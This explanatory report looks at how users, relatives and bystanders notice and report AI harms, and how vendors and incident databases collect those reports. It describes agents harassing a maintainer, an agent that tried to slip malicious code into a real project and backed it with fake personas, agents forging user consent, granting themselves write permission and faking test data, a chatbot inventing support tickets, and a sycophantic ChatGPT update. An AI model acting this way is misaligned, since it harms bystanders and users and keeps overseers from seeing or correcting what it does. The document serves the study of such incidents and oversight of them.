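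The questions explain part of the difference. The form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious, alive or a real person, which probably raised both figures. It had no question about loss of insight, which means not recognizing one's own beliefs as a sign of illness. The raters still found it in 54 of the 90 accounts from relatives and others, which is the main reason not to rely on the user to notice. Twenty-one users described it too, presumably after they had regained some perspective. Twenty-four relatives, compared with six users, described symptoms that were still going on, when there was still time to help.

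But the study can't show that relatives noticed first. The form had no question about when they became worried, and the researchers did not pair users' and relatives' accounts of the same episode. Morrin and colleagues also point out that relatives may have written about more severe or conspicuous cases.

The raters recorded isolation in 105 accounts, along with 61 broken relationships, 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs and 9 arrests. Four accounts described a user's death by suicide, so someone else had to report them.

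These accounts don't show how common such harm is, because people whose chatbot use went well had no reason to look for the form. ChatGPT, which has about 900 million weekly users, appeared in 126 of the accounts. If one affected household in ten found the form, those 126 accounts would imply 1,260 cases. If only one in 10,000 did, they would imply 1.26 million, and the data don't favor either figure. The percentages within the sample can't safely be generalized either. A family that has just been through a hospital admission is more likely to look for a support group, so the 21% admission rate doesn't mean that a fifth of people with such delusions end up in the hospital.

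The accounts can't establish causes either, because nobody verified them and 52 of the 95 users already had a psychiatric diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection, which is about right. The findings give vendors and doctors good reason to investigate, and show that relatives can supply information that users may not.

### Users who complained to the platform

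Some users do recognize harm and try to report it. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. A few had tried to complain to the company and described being deflected, blamed or ignored.

One participant's companion on the Nomi.AI app developed a sexual fetish that no instruction would stop. The participant said that when users raised such problems in the developers' forums, the lead developer would suggest that they must have said something to prompt the behavior, and the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who were asking in good faith. A second participant left Nomi.AI because its team became confrontational with people who posted legitimate problems. A third received a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at Replika, another companion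 app, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's safeguards. A fourth filed a formal disability complaint against OpenAI about how its safety system had treated them, and had heard nothing after more than a month.

These complaints are too few to show how companies usually respond. Eom and colleagues also recruited participants from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, and took their accounts as authoritative without trying to verify them. The moderator's suspicion may have been reasonable, since some users deliberately provoke chatbots. But a company that starts from that suspicion will discourage honest users from reporting again. It would probably be even less helpful to a relative, who can't show it the conversation.

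Users who recognize a problem don't always complain or even use the product less. One participant said of their emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Participants who saw harm in their AI companions generally kept using them.

People around the user can also raise false alarms. One participant disliked it when others assumed they had "a certain pathology" and needed rescuing. Another posted a screenshot of a conversation with their AI companion, then deleted it within two hours because strangers were calling them psychotic. People who expect that reaction have a reason to hide their chatbot use, which makes it harder for their families to notice a problem. Attachment to a chatbot is not a delusion, and relatives have better grounds for concern when someone stops sleeping or cuts off their friends.

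### An agent that attacked a stranger

When an agent harms a stranger, its user may not notice. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and helps decide what changes go into it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh refused it because the project requires a human to be involved in every contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog, accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping."

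Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and he had experimented with coding agents himself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he therefore didn't take the post for the work of an obsessive human who might want to hurt him. Someone with less experience of agents could easily have been frightened. But even Shambaugh could not find out whose agent it was, so he had to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs.

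The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack before coming forward anonymously. This person was both user and deployer, and had arranged to monitor the agent very little. By the owner's account, which Shambaugh quotes, they had told the agent to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent mentioned a comment from a maintainer, the owner usually told it to respond without asking. After it passed on complaints about the attack, the owner replied, "you should act more professional," and still let it carry on.

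Nobody has verified that account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without being told to, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He was the target of the post, but he gives evidence for each possibility. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Whichever explanation is right, the report has to come from the target or another bystander, because an inattentive owner won't notice the attack and an owner who ordered it won't report it.

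About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, he writes, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article containing quotations from him that an AI had invented, and had to retract it. Most people would not have the time and skill to spend hours drafting a detailed reply on the day of the attack, as he did. *Incident 1373* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, still lists the agent's owner and underlying model as not identified.

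### The fake accounts in a British government test

Five months later, bystanders caught an agent without realizing it was an AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running agents on a simulated hacking challenge. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the vendors' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into myNetwork, a real network scanner project on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly inferred that the project would lead it to its target in the simulation.

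Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 internship rejections when he found the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page (Reuters, 2026). The agent replied from an account it had created, miraholt31, that the code was harmless. It also edited its earlier submission and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. The agent then used a second account it had created, "Lena Brandt," supposedly an engineer in Germany, to claim that she had independently reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

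The maintainer could therefore see two apparent strangers vouching for the code and one warning against it. The agent had also sent the maintainer deceptive emails. The published accounts give no sign that either GitHub profile was marked as an AI, and Demir thought his opponent was a human hacker because it was "clearly lying" to him. The replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help him examine it, and both confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the code "for security reasons." Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it isn't publicly known whether the maintainer suspected an AI.

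The calculation that many weak observers can together find a fault assumed that they judge independently. This case complicates it, because an agent that can open accounts can also invent observers who see nothing wrong. A maintainer who counted opinions would have sided with the agent. Demir's evidence was better because anyone with the skill could check it by running the code safely. Few people without technical training could have done that, so the case is stronger evidence that outsiders are useful than that lay outsiders are.

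AISI learned about the attack from its own security monitoring, not from Demir or the maintainer. On July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious submission and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI later informed GitHub and the people the agent had dealt with, and Demir was shocked that he had been arguing with an AI. Demir and the maintainer had kept the code out of the project, but they couldn't have stopped the agent because they didn't know that AISI was running it.

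### Where a bystander can complain

Demir didn't know that an agent was involved, and Shambaugh knew but couldn't find its owner. Relatives of a chatbot user usually know which product the person uses but can't open the account. Technical experts can have similar trouble. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

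For now, bystanders should often complain to the platform where the agent acted, since a platform can suspend an account without knowing who or what is behind it. GitHub suspended the fake accounts in the AISI case. Bystanders should save copies of what they saw before they complain, because the platform may remove the evidence. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, whereas Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep Rathbun's account as a public record. Suspending an account doesn't stop the agent, which may open another.

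### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an agent's owner. It relies on most capable agents sending what they read to a model on a vendor's computers. The vendor's log links each request to a customer's account, but the vendor can't see what the agent does in the outside world. The victim can see this, but doesn't know which account is involved. The proposed method connects the agent's behavior to the account by giving the agent something recognizable to read.

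The victim reports the agent to an authority that the vendor trusts, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts a distinctive piece of text, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, for example by replying to the agent with a message that includes the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. It then gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its logs for requests containing the code. A match identifies the session and the account, so the vendor can warn the owner or shut the agent down. If the last six characters are random letters and digits, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes, so a chance match is very unlikely.

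An owner who wants to avoid detection could have software remove or reword anything that looks like a code before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs that information to respond sensibly, so removing it would make the agent worse at its task. If the authority could choose among ten topics and ten tones, a single exchange would allow only 100 combinations, and many innocent sessions might match the chosen one. Three exchanges would allow a million combinations. In the researchers' tests, exact codes were detected almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and the canaries based on meaning still worked despite attempts to remove them.

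The method needs no help from the owner, but the vendor must keep its logs long enough, search them on request and not tip off the owner. The vendor must also refuse improper requests, because the same search could expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authenticated authorities, limit how many each can make and keep a record of them. A bystander who wants a search therefore has to persuade an authority to request one.

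Tracing fails if the owner runs the model on their own computers, because then no vendor has a log. It also fails if the agent has stopped reading replies. For example, a person who receives one bad email from an agent that has already finished its task can reply with a code, but a model might never process the reply. If nobody knows which vendor's model the agent uses, the authority has to ask several vendors.

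Rathbun would have been a fairly good candidate for tracing this way. It kept answering comments on GitHub for days after the attack, so GitHub could have put a code in a comment for it to read. The owner had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. GitHub would therefore have had to ask each company, but the company whose model had read the comment could have found the account.

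In the AISI case, the agent was also reading and answering comments, so searching Anthropic's logs for a code posted in the discussion might have led to AISI. But Demir thought he was dealing with a human and had no reason to request a search. He had also asked Claude for help, and if he had pasted in a comment containing the code, the search would have matched his account too. Sending the code in a private message to the suspicious account would avoid most such false matches.

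A bystander might not learn much even from a successful trace. The vendor could stop the agent without naming its owner, and an authority might need legal process to obtain the account details. Shambaugh, for example, might have learned only that Rathbun was no longer running.

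## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. People who disliked it knew which company to complain to, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case concerns a chatbot's replies rather than an agent's actions, but it is unusually well documented and shows ordinary users exposing a problem that the vendor's own tests had missed.

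### From release to rollback

OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested candidate versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but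 says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. These accounts are hard to reconcile. In either case, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the good A/B results over the testers' unease.

OpenAI began releasing the update to all users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users started complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to say it was "proud" of someone for deciding to stop taking their medication. On Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying." Late that night, OpenAI changed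 the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, according to Fortune, Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would probably get it later that day.

Public complaints helped reverse the update within days, although testers' unease had not stopped its release. But the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. Users had objected to a sudden change, and the rollback mainly undid that change. In March, Altman and other executives had received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were early signs of the same problem, but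 the people who sent them were delighted with ChatGPT.

### How ratings rewarded flattery

During part of a model's training, the vendor gives it prompts, scores its answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

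An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal is slightly higher for the candid answer, but users rate the flattering one much higher.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
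| Total if ratings count for 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With the larger weight on ratings, training pushes the model toward flattery even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher. OpenAI did not disclose the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the flattery.

The A/B test could not correct this mistake because it, like the training, largely measured whether users liked the responses. A model rewarded in training for whatever users like will almost certainly do well on such a test.

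Experiments confirm that people rate flattery highly even when it harms their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or didn't. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

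Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a larger share of thumbs-up than average to conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs, or in which they left moral judgments or personal decisions to it. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, and those users often expressed regret. The researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a better answer, but the data give no sign that users generally notice and dislike this kind of influence.

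A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, not whether the chatbot's praise was deserved or whether it says the same to everyone. A thumbs-down is only a little more informative, since the user may have found the answer wrong, rude or too long. Engineers need to know the reason for a complaint and whether the problem occurs across many answers. A user can tell them both by writing that ChatGPT calls every idea brilliant.

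The people who complained about the update may not have been those who rated it highly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the version that users in the A/B test had liked. If, for example, 60% of users mildly preferred the new version and 5% found it appalling, the update would still look like a success in the average rating.

OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, because *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already shown, with simulated users, that training on user feedback can produce harmful behavior.

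### What made the fault easy to see

Flattery is hard to detect from a single answer. Someone told that their business plan is promising can't tell whether the plan is good or the chatbot praises every plan. Asking about the soggy cereal cafe was a good test because the user already knew what an honest adviser would say.

Other users have found similar methods. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Users noticed stock phrases of praise, submitted ideas they knew to be bad, compared ChatGPT with other chatbots, and caught it reversing its position when they reworded a question. None of these methods takes technical training. Complaints about sycophancy continued long after the rollback, but the study found the discussions by searching for the topic, so it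 doesn't measure how common such complaints were.

The update's flattery was also easy to see in the text. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that was just as agreeable but less obvious about it. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix faulty models with two chatbots. One corrected the students' misconceptions, while the other went along with them in a similar tone. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated both about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 never noticed that one was more agreeable. Some blamed their own questions for the poorer help, and people who think a failure is their own fault are unlikely to report it.

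Users might recognize flattery better if someone asked them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots for sycophancy scored the deliberately sycophantic ones 2.3 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. These chatbots may have been more blatant than the one Bo and colleagues built, but a vendor that wants to detect flattery should probably ask users about it, as well as whether they liked the answer.

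Frequency also made the flattery easier to notice, since someone who overlooked the first gushing reply would soon see another. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a rarer fault from ChatGPT's records. A user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, without checking what the user meant or making a backup. The user saw the damage at once, but this fault appears only when someone makes a similarly unclear request and then runs the code. Like this fault, an agent's overreach will usually appear only in particular circumstances.

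The flattery also reached users of every kind, so people who saw a complaint could confirm it from their own chats. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicenter was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. Only people who had felt the shaking could be sure that ChatGPT was wrong, and dealing with the earthquake was more urgent for them than posting about the error.

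Finally, a single screenshot could show the flattery, which was often funny. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that likes and reposts on X served as a crude count of reports and made it clear that the problem was widespread. They contrast this with Reddit threads from around the same time about people who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of those cases built up over weeks, and no single message showed what had gone wrong. Readers saw a series of sad personal stories, and OpenAI took no comparably quick and public action. It also had no simple remedy, because rolling back one update would not have solved a problem that had begun earlier.

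Even users who recognize flattery don't always act on it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites the chat transcripts of two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but still became more delusional.

### Reading conversations for signs of trouble

OpenAI has since developed a way to look for faults that nobody reports. Sheahan's method uses stored ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and support their verdicts with quotations. They then group and summarize similar cases so that staff can see patterns across millions of conversations.

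Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users appeared unable to notice some of the faults the judges identified, but others were obvious and infuriating. In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish some work in the background, and the user waited for hours before it admitted that it could not. For an agent, that would count as misstating what it did.

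Sheahan checked the method in two ways. From the conversations alone, the judges reproduced known differences between three generations of ChatGPT models, such as GPT-5 being less chatty than GPT-4o. She also compared their severity scores with those of human experts on a test set. Newer and more capable judges agreed more closely with the experts and were better at finding real faults without raising false alarms. But the test set contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does. If a judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, 80% of its flags will be right when half of the conversations are bad, but only about 4% will be right when 1% are bad.

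Searching only conversations in which the user's mood worsens will also miss most violations, unless such conversations are very common. For example, if the mood worsens in one conversation in ten (an invented figure), and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they hold only about 18% of all violations. The search is especially likely to miss flattery, because flattered users tend to be happy. A vendor that relied on this method alone could repeat part of the mistake of April 2025.

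Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by screening 1.5 million Claude conversations regardless of the user's mood. They found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and that most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. But they used AI judges to check only for types of harm they had defined beforehand. A vendor could use both methods, since Sheahan's is better suited to problems nobody has thought of.

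Both methods involve software reading very personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues worked from automated summaries and did not view users' data without permission, but they acknowledge that the summaries were not always faithful. Strict privacy protection therefore makes the findings harder to check, even for the vendor's own researchers. Sheahan's method can't find faults that affect only users who don't let OpenAI use their data.

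### Whether people still need to report

This method may reduce the need for explicit reports, because it works even if hardly anyone would fill in a form and can find faults that users miss. It should also improve as the judges do. But the judges still depended on what users had written in five of Sheahan's seven published examples, where the user had objected, expressed frustration or described the damage in the chat. She notes that the macro's fault would have been hard to detect without the user's description of what had happened.

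This suggests teaching users to tell the chatbot or agent what it did wrong in the same conversation. "You deleted rows I wanted to keep" takes a few seconds to type and puts the complaint next to the evidence. Urgent problems still need a separate report, since nobody may read the conversation for months, if ever.

The opposing view is that people's reports are the only evidence a vendor doesn't control. OpenAI chooses which conversations to search, writes the rules that the judges apply and decides what to publish. A company may also not look for a problem even when it has the data. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Dai and colleagues, who propose a structured public reporting system, warn that a vendor that manages its own reports may define the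 problem too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can put pressure on a vendor, but it knows little beyond what people tell it.

"Only" is too strong, because outsiders can also run experiments, as Cheng and colleagues did, and journalists can interview employees. The vendor also controls any report sent through its own form. But the complaints of April 2025 were public, so OpenAI could not set them aside in private as it had done with the testers' unease.

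Developers also need reports from people who were never in the conversation. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly harsh tactics. The judge found the case because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If the user had stayed cheerful, the search would have missed the conversation, and OpenAI might have learned of it only if the girl or someone close to her complained.

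## Incident records built from users' posts and news stories

The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery worked partly because many people saw them. Most posts about a misbehaving agent get little attention, but researchers can collect them and count similar cases. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, does this with posts on X. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds it.

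### How a post becomes an incident

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the Observatory's method and reports what it found between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The paper defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or deployers want. The Observatory counts a wider range of behavior, which the paper calls scheming-related. An agent that openly ignores an instruction or lies about its work can qualify. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory calls all of these loss-of-control incidents, a term that sounds much more serious than most of them are.

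First, software searches for posts that mention AI together with either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts in five months. A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep a post when in doubt, which left 183,420. The researchers call these posts "transcripts", but a post could pass this rough filter without containing one.

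Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post needed clear evidence, usually a screenshot or a shared chat, of behavior that looked disobedient or covert, and an ordinary mistake had to be a less plausible explanation. Claude had instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

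These rules exclude much of what ordinary users might report. Someone who writes "my agent deleted my photos" without a screenshot will score too low to count, even if it's true. Claude also had to give a score of 0 when a user or an outsider had tricked the AI, unless the AI went beyond what the trick called for, so the count largely omits hijacked agents. It also had to dismiss posts from people who seemed paranoid or were role-playing with a chatbot about its consciousness. Dismissing these posts makes the count more credible, but it excludes people like the chatbot users whose relatives wrote to the Human Line Project.

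The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and the only one that scored 8 was the MJ Rathbun agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which Shambaugh, rather than the agent's user, made public.

The researchers tested Claude's scoring by comparing it with two experts' scores on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than a person, because the consensus was mostly an average of the experts' scores, and an average is easier to agree with than one person's opinion.

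A sample of 52 is also too small to reveal a low rate of false positives, the error that matters most here because fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave such a score to 0.2% of the roughly 183,000 posts it judged, about 366 of the 895 posts with that score would be false positives. The same base rate problem makes most flags from agent users false even when users are rarely wrong.

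### What the users saw

Users could notice some of the incidents without technical knowledge. In one, Claude was working on a website and produced a message that looked as if the user had written it: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the site, deleting files as it did so. When the user confronted it, Claude said the message had come from the user. The user knew they hadn't written it and had the conversation as evidence. An outsider can't tell from a screenshot who wrote the message, but Anthropic could presumably find out from its logs.

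This fault seems to recur. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's later findings, describes agents that inserted fake user messages to simulate consent. One invented an instruction to delete a folder of source code, imitating the user's writing style. Any user can look for messages they didn't write, so such messages would be a good addition to the vendors' lists of warning signs.

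In a second case, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user over several months that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were going through an internal review. It supplied ticket numbers, promised answers within 48 to 72 hours and described ways of passing problems to human staff. Grok had no access to any such system, and admitted this when the user confronted it. The user had a long record of the conversation, but each promise would have looked reasonable when Grok made it.

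A ticket number from a chatbot doesn't prove that anyone has received the complaint, so users should send anything important through the vendor's own form or button.

A third incident would have been much harder for a layperson to catch. A Gemini agent changed a line in a settings file from "contents: read" to "contents: write", which gave it permission to alter files it was only supposed to read. To notice the change, someone had to open the file, or a list of changes to it, and understand what the line controlled.

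In several cases the evidence includes a confession from the AI. One coding agent kept claiming to have fixed a fault, then invented data to make the fix appear to work, and said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry." The false data is good evidence of what the agent did, but its explanation is weak evidence of its motive, because a sycophantic chatbot may well confess if an angry user demands it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a similar warning about an AI's written reasoning, which is the main evidence in some incidents. A user who reports a problem should therefore document the missing file or false result as well as the confession.

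### Whether incidents really rose fivefold

The Observatory's best-known finding is that incidents rose much faster than online discussion of AI's failings.

| Posts or incidents | October 12 to November 12 | February 9 to March 12 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7 times |
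| Separate incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The increase in incidents was far too large to be random variation, but it could have several causes, including worse agent behavior, more people using agents, and more willingness to post good evidence.

Repeated posts about one famous case add little to the incident count. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety work at Meta, had an agent that kept deleting her email. Her story spread widely on X in February 2026, and 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts were about it. The researchers counted these posts as one incident, so 111 of the 197 duplicates they removed came from this case. They can't remove its indirect effect. People who saw Yue's screenshots may have recognized something similar in their own work and posted about it, which would raise the count even if agents were behaving no worse than before.

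The researchers made some errors in merging posts into incidents. They counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although by their own descriptions two were later reports of events already on the list and another was a round-up of failures by several agents. They also treated 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory as one incident, even though the posts spanned 90 days and their own rules treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of separate events. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, and both are small compared with a rise from 65 to 319.

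Doctored screenshots are a bigger problem for the total number of incidents than for the trend. Anyone with basic editing skills can alter a screenshot or crop out the instructions that provoked the behavior, whereas a link to a shared chat is hard to fake. Claude looked for signs of jokes, scams and advertising, and the researchers investigated some cases further, but a careful forgery could easily pass. If a steady 20% of incidents were fake, the true total would be 558 instead of 698, but the increase would still be 4.9-fold. Fakes could explain the increase only if they became much more common over those five months.

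Growing use is the most serious alternative explanation for the rise in incidents. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and several vendors released more capable coding agents by March. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, the same failure rate would produce five times as many incidents. The 1.7-fold rise in screened posts doesn't rule this out, because it measures how much people talk about AI misbehavior, not how much work agents do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many interactions went without problems, so they can't tell whether agents became more likely to misbehave. Still, the data show that many more people were publishing plausible evidence of a problem, which is useful to know even if growing use caused most of the rise.

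The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported this near-doubling, but the increase partly reflects an unusually quiet June. June averaged about 5.3 incidents a day, roughly half the March peak of 10.5 that IT之家 gives, while July averaged 9.9, slightly below that peak. The record came in the 30 days to August 7, with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, about 8% more than in March. The total for 2026 had reached 1,664 by August 9.

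OpenAI and Anthropic also announced in the second half of July that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The news coverage may have led more people to post about their own agents.

### People whose experience never reaches X

An incident enters the Observatory's records only if someone notices it, considers it important and posts evidence on X. Eastern Eye reports that most people who did so in 2026 were software developers using AI at work. The records are therefore good evidence of what technically skilled people notice, but much weaker evidence of what receptionists or retired people notice.

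Even developers often don't post about what they see, because a screenshot from work may show a client's data or an employer's code, which many of them can't publish. Incident records therefore probably miss some of the most serious cases, since companies tend to protect their most important systems most strictly. Non-technical users have fewer such secrets, but they may not realize that an agent has done anything unusual, and many have no X account.

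Bystanders are also missing from these records. When an agent removed a gym member from a waiting list, for example, the member might have seen only that their place was gone, and so had no screenshot of an AI to post.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They are very likely right, although some of the incidents they counted may be false. Nobody can estimate from these data how much higher the true number is, because the share of affected users who post on X is unknown.

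### Databases that depend on the news

Anyone can suggest an incident to the AI Incident Database through a public form. Submissions wait in a queue until editors from the database's small community turn them into numbered incidents, each linked to at least one published report. The headings often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors generally repeat published claims without confirming them.

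The five incidents on the database's front page in late September 2026 give a sense of what it collects. Two were about police officers who used a license-plate reader system to track women. One man had allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbor with AI, and another had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. In the fifth, an AI program that takes notes at medical appointments had added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. Only the fifth involved an AI system misstating something while doing its task, and none involved an agent going beyond its task.

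That last case also shows what news can add. The patient needed no technical training to know that she hadn't taken psychedelic mushrooms. Australia's national broadcaster interviewed her, and her experience entered a permanent public record even though she may never have heard of the database. A reporter can also ask the company and the doctor for their side, which nobody does for most posts on X.

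Journalists choose stories that interest their readers, so records built from news stories leave out other incidents. Baude's lost syllabus made the news partly because he is a law professor who publicized it. If an agent deleted a week of appointments at a dental practice and the receptionists restored them from a printed copy, few newspapers would report it. They are even less likely to report near misses.

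News-based records can also appear late. One of the police cases came from an October 2022 Kansas television report, which reached the database's front page nearly four years later. Atherton (2025), who writes the database's regular summaries, notes that some incidents come to light late and others wait for processing. In the July 2024 *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2024) describes the entries as a fraction of an unknowable total, limited by what people report and what the editors have time to handle.

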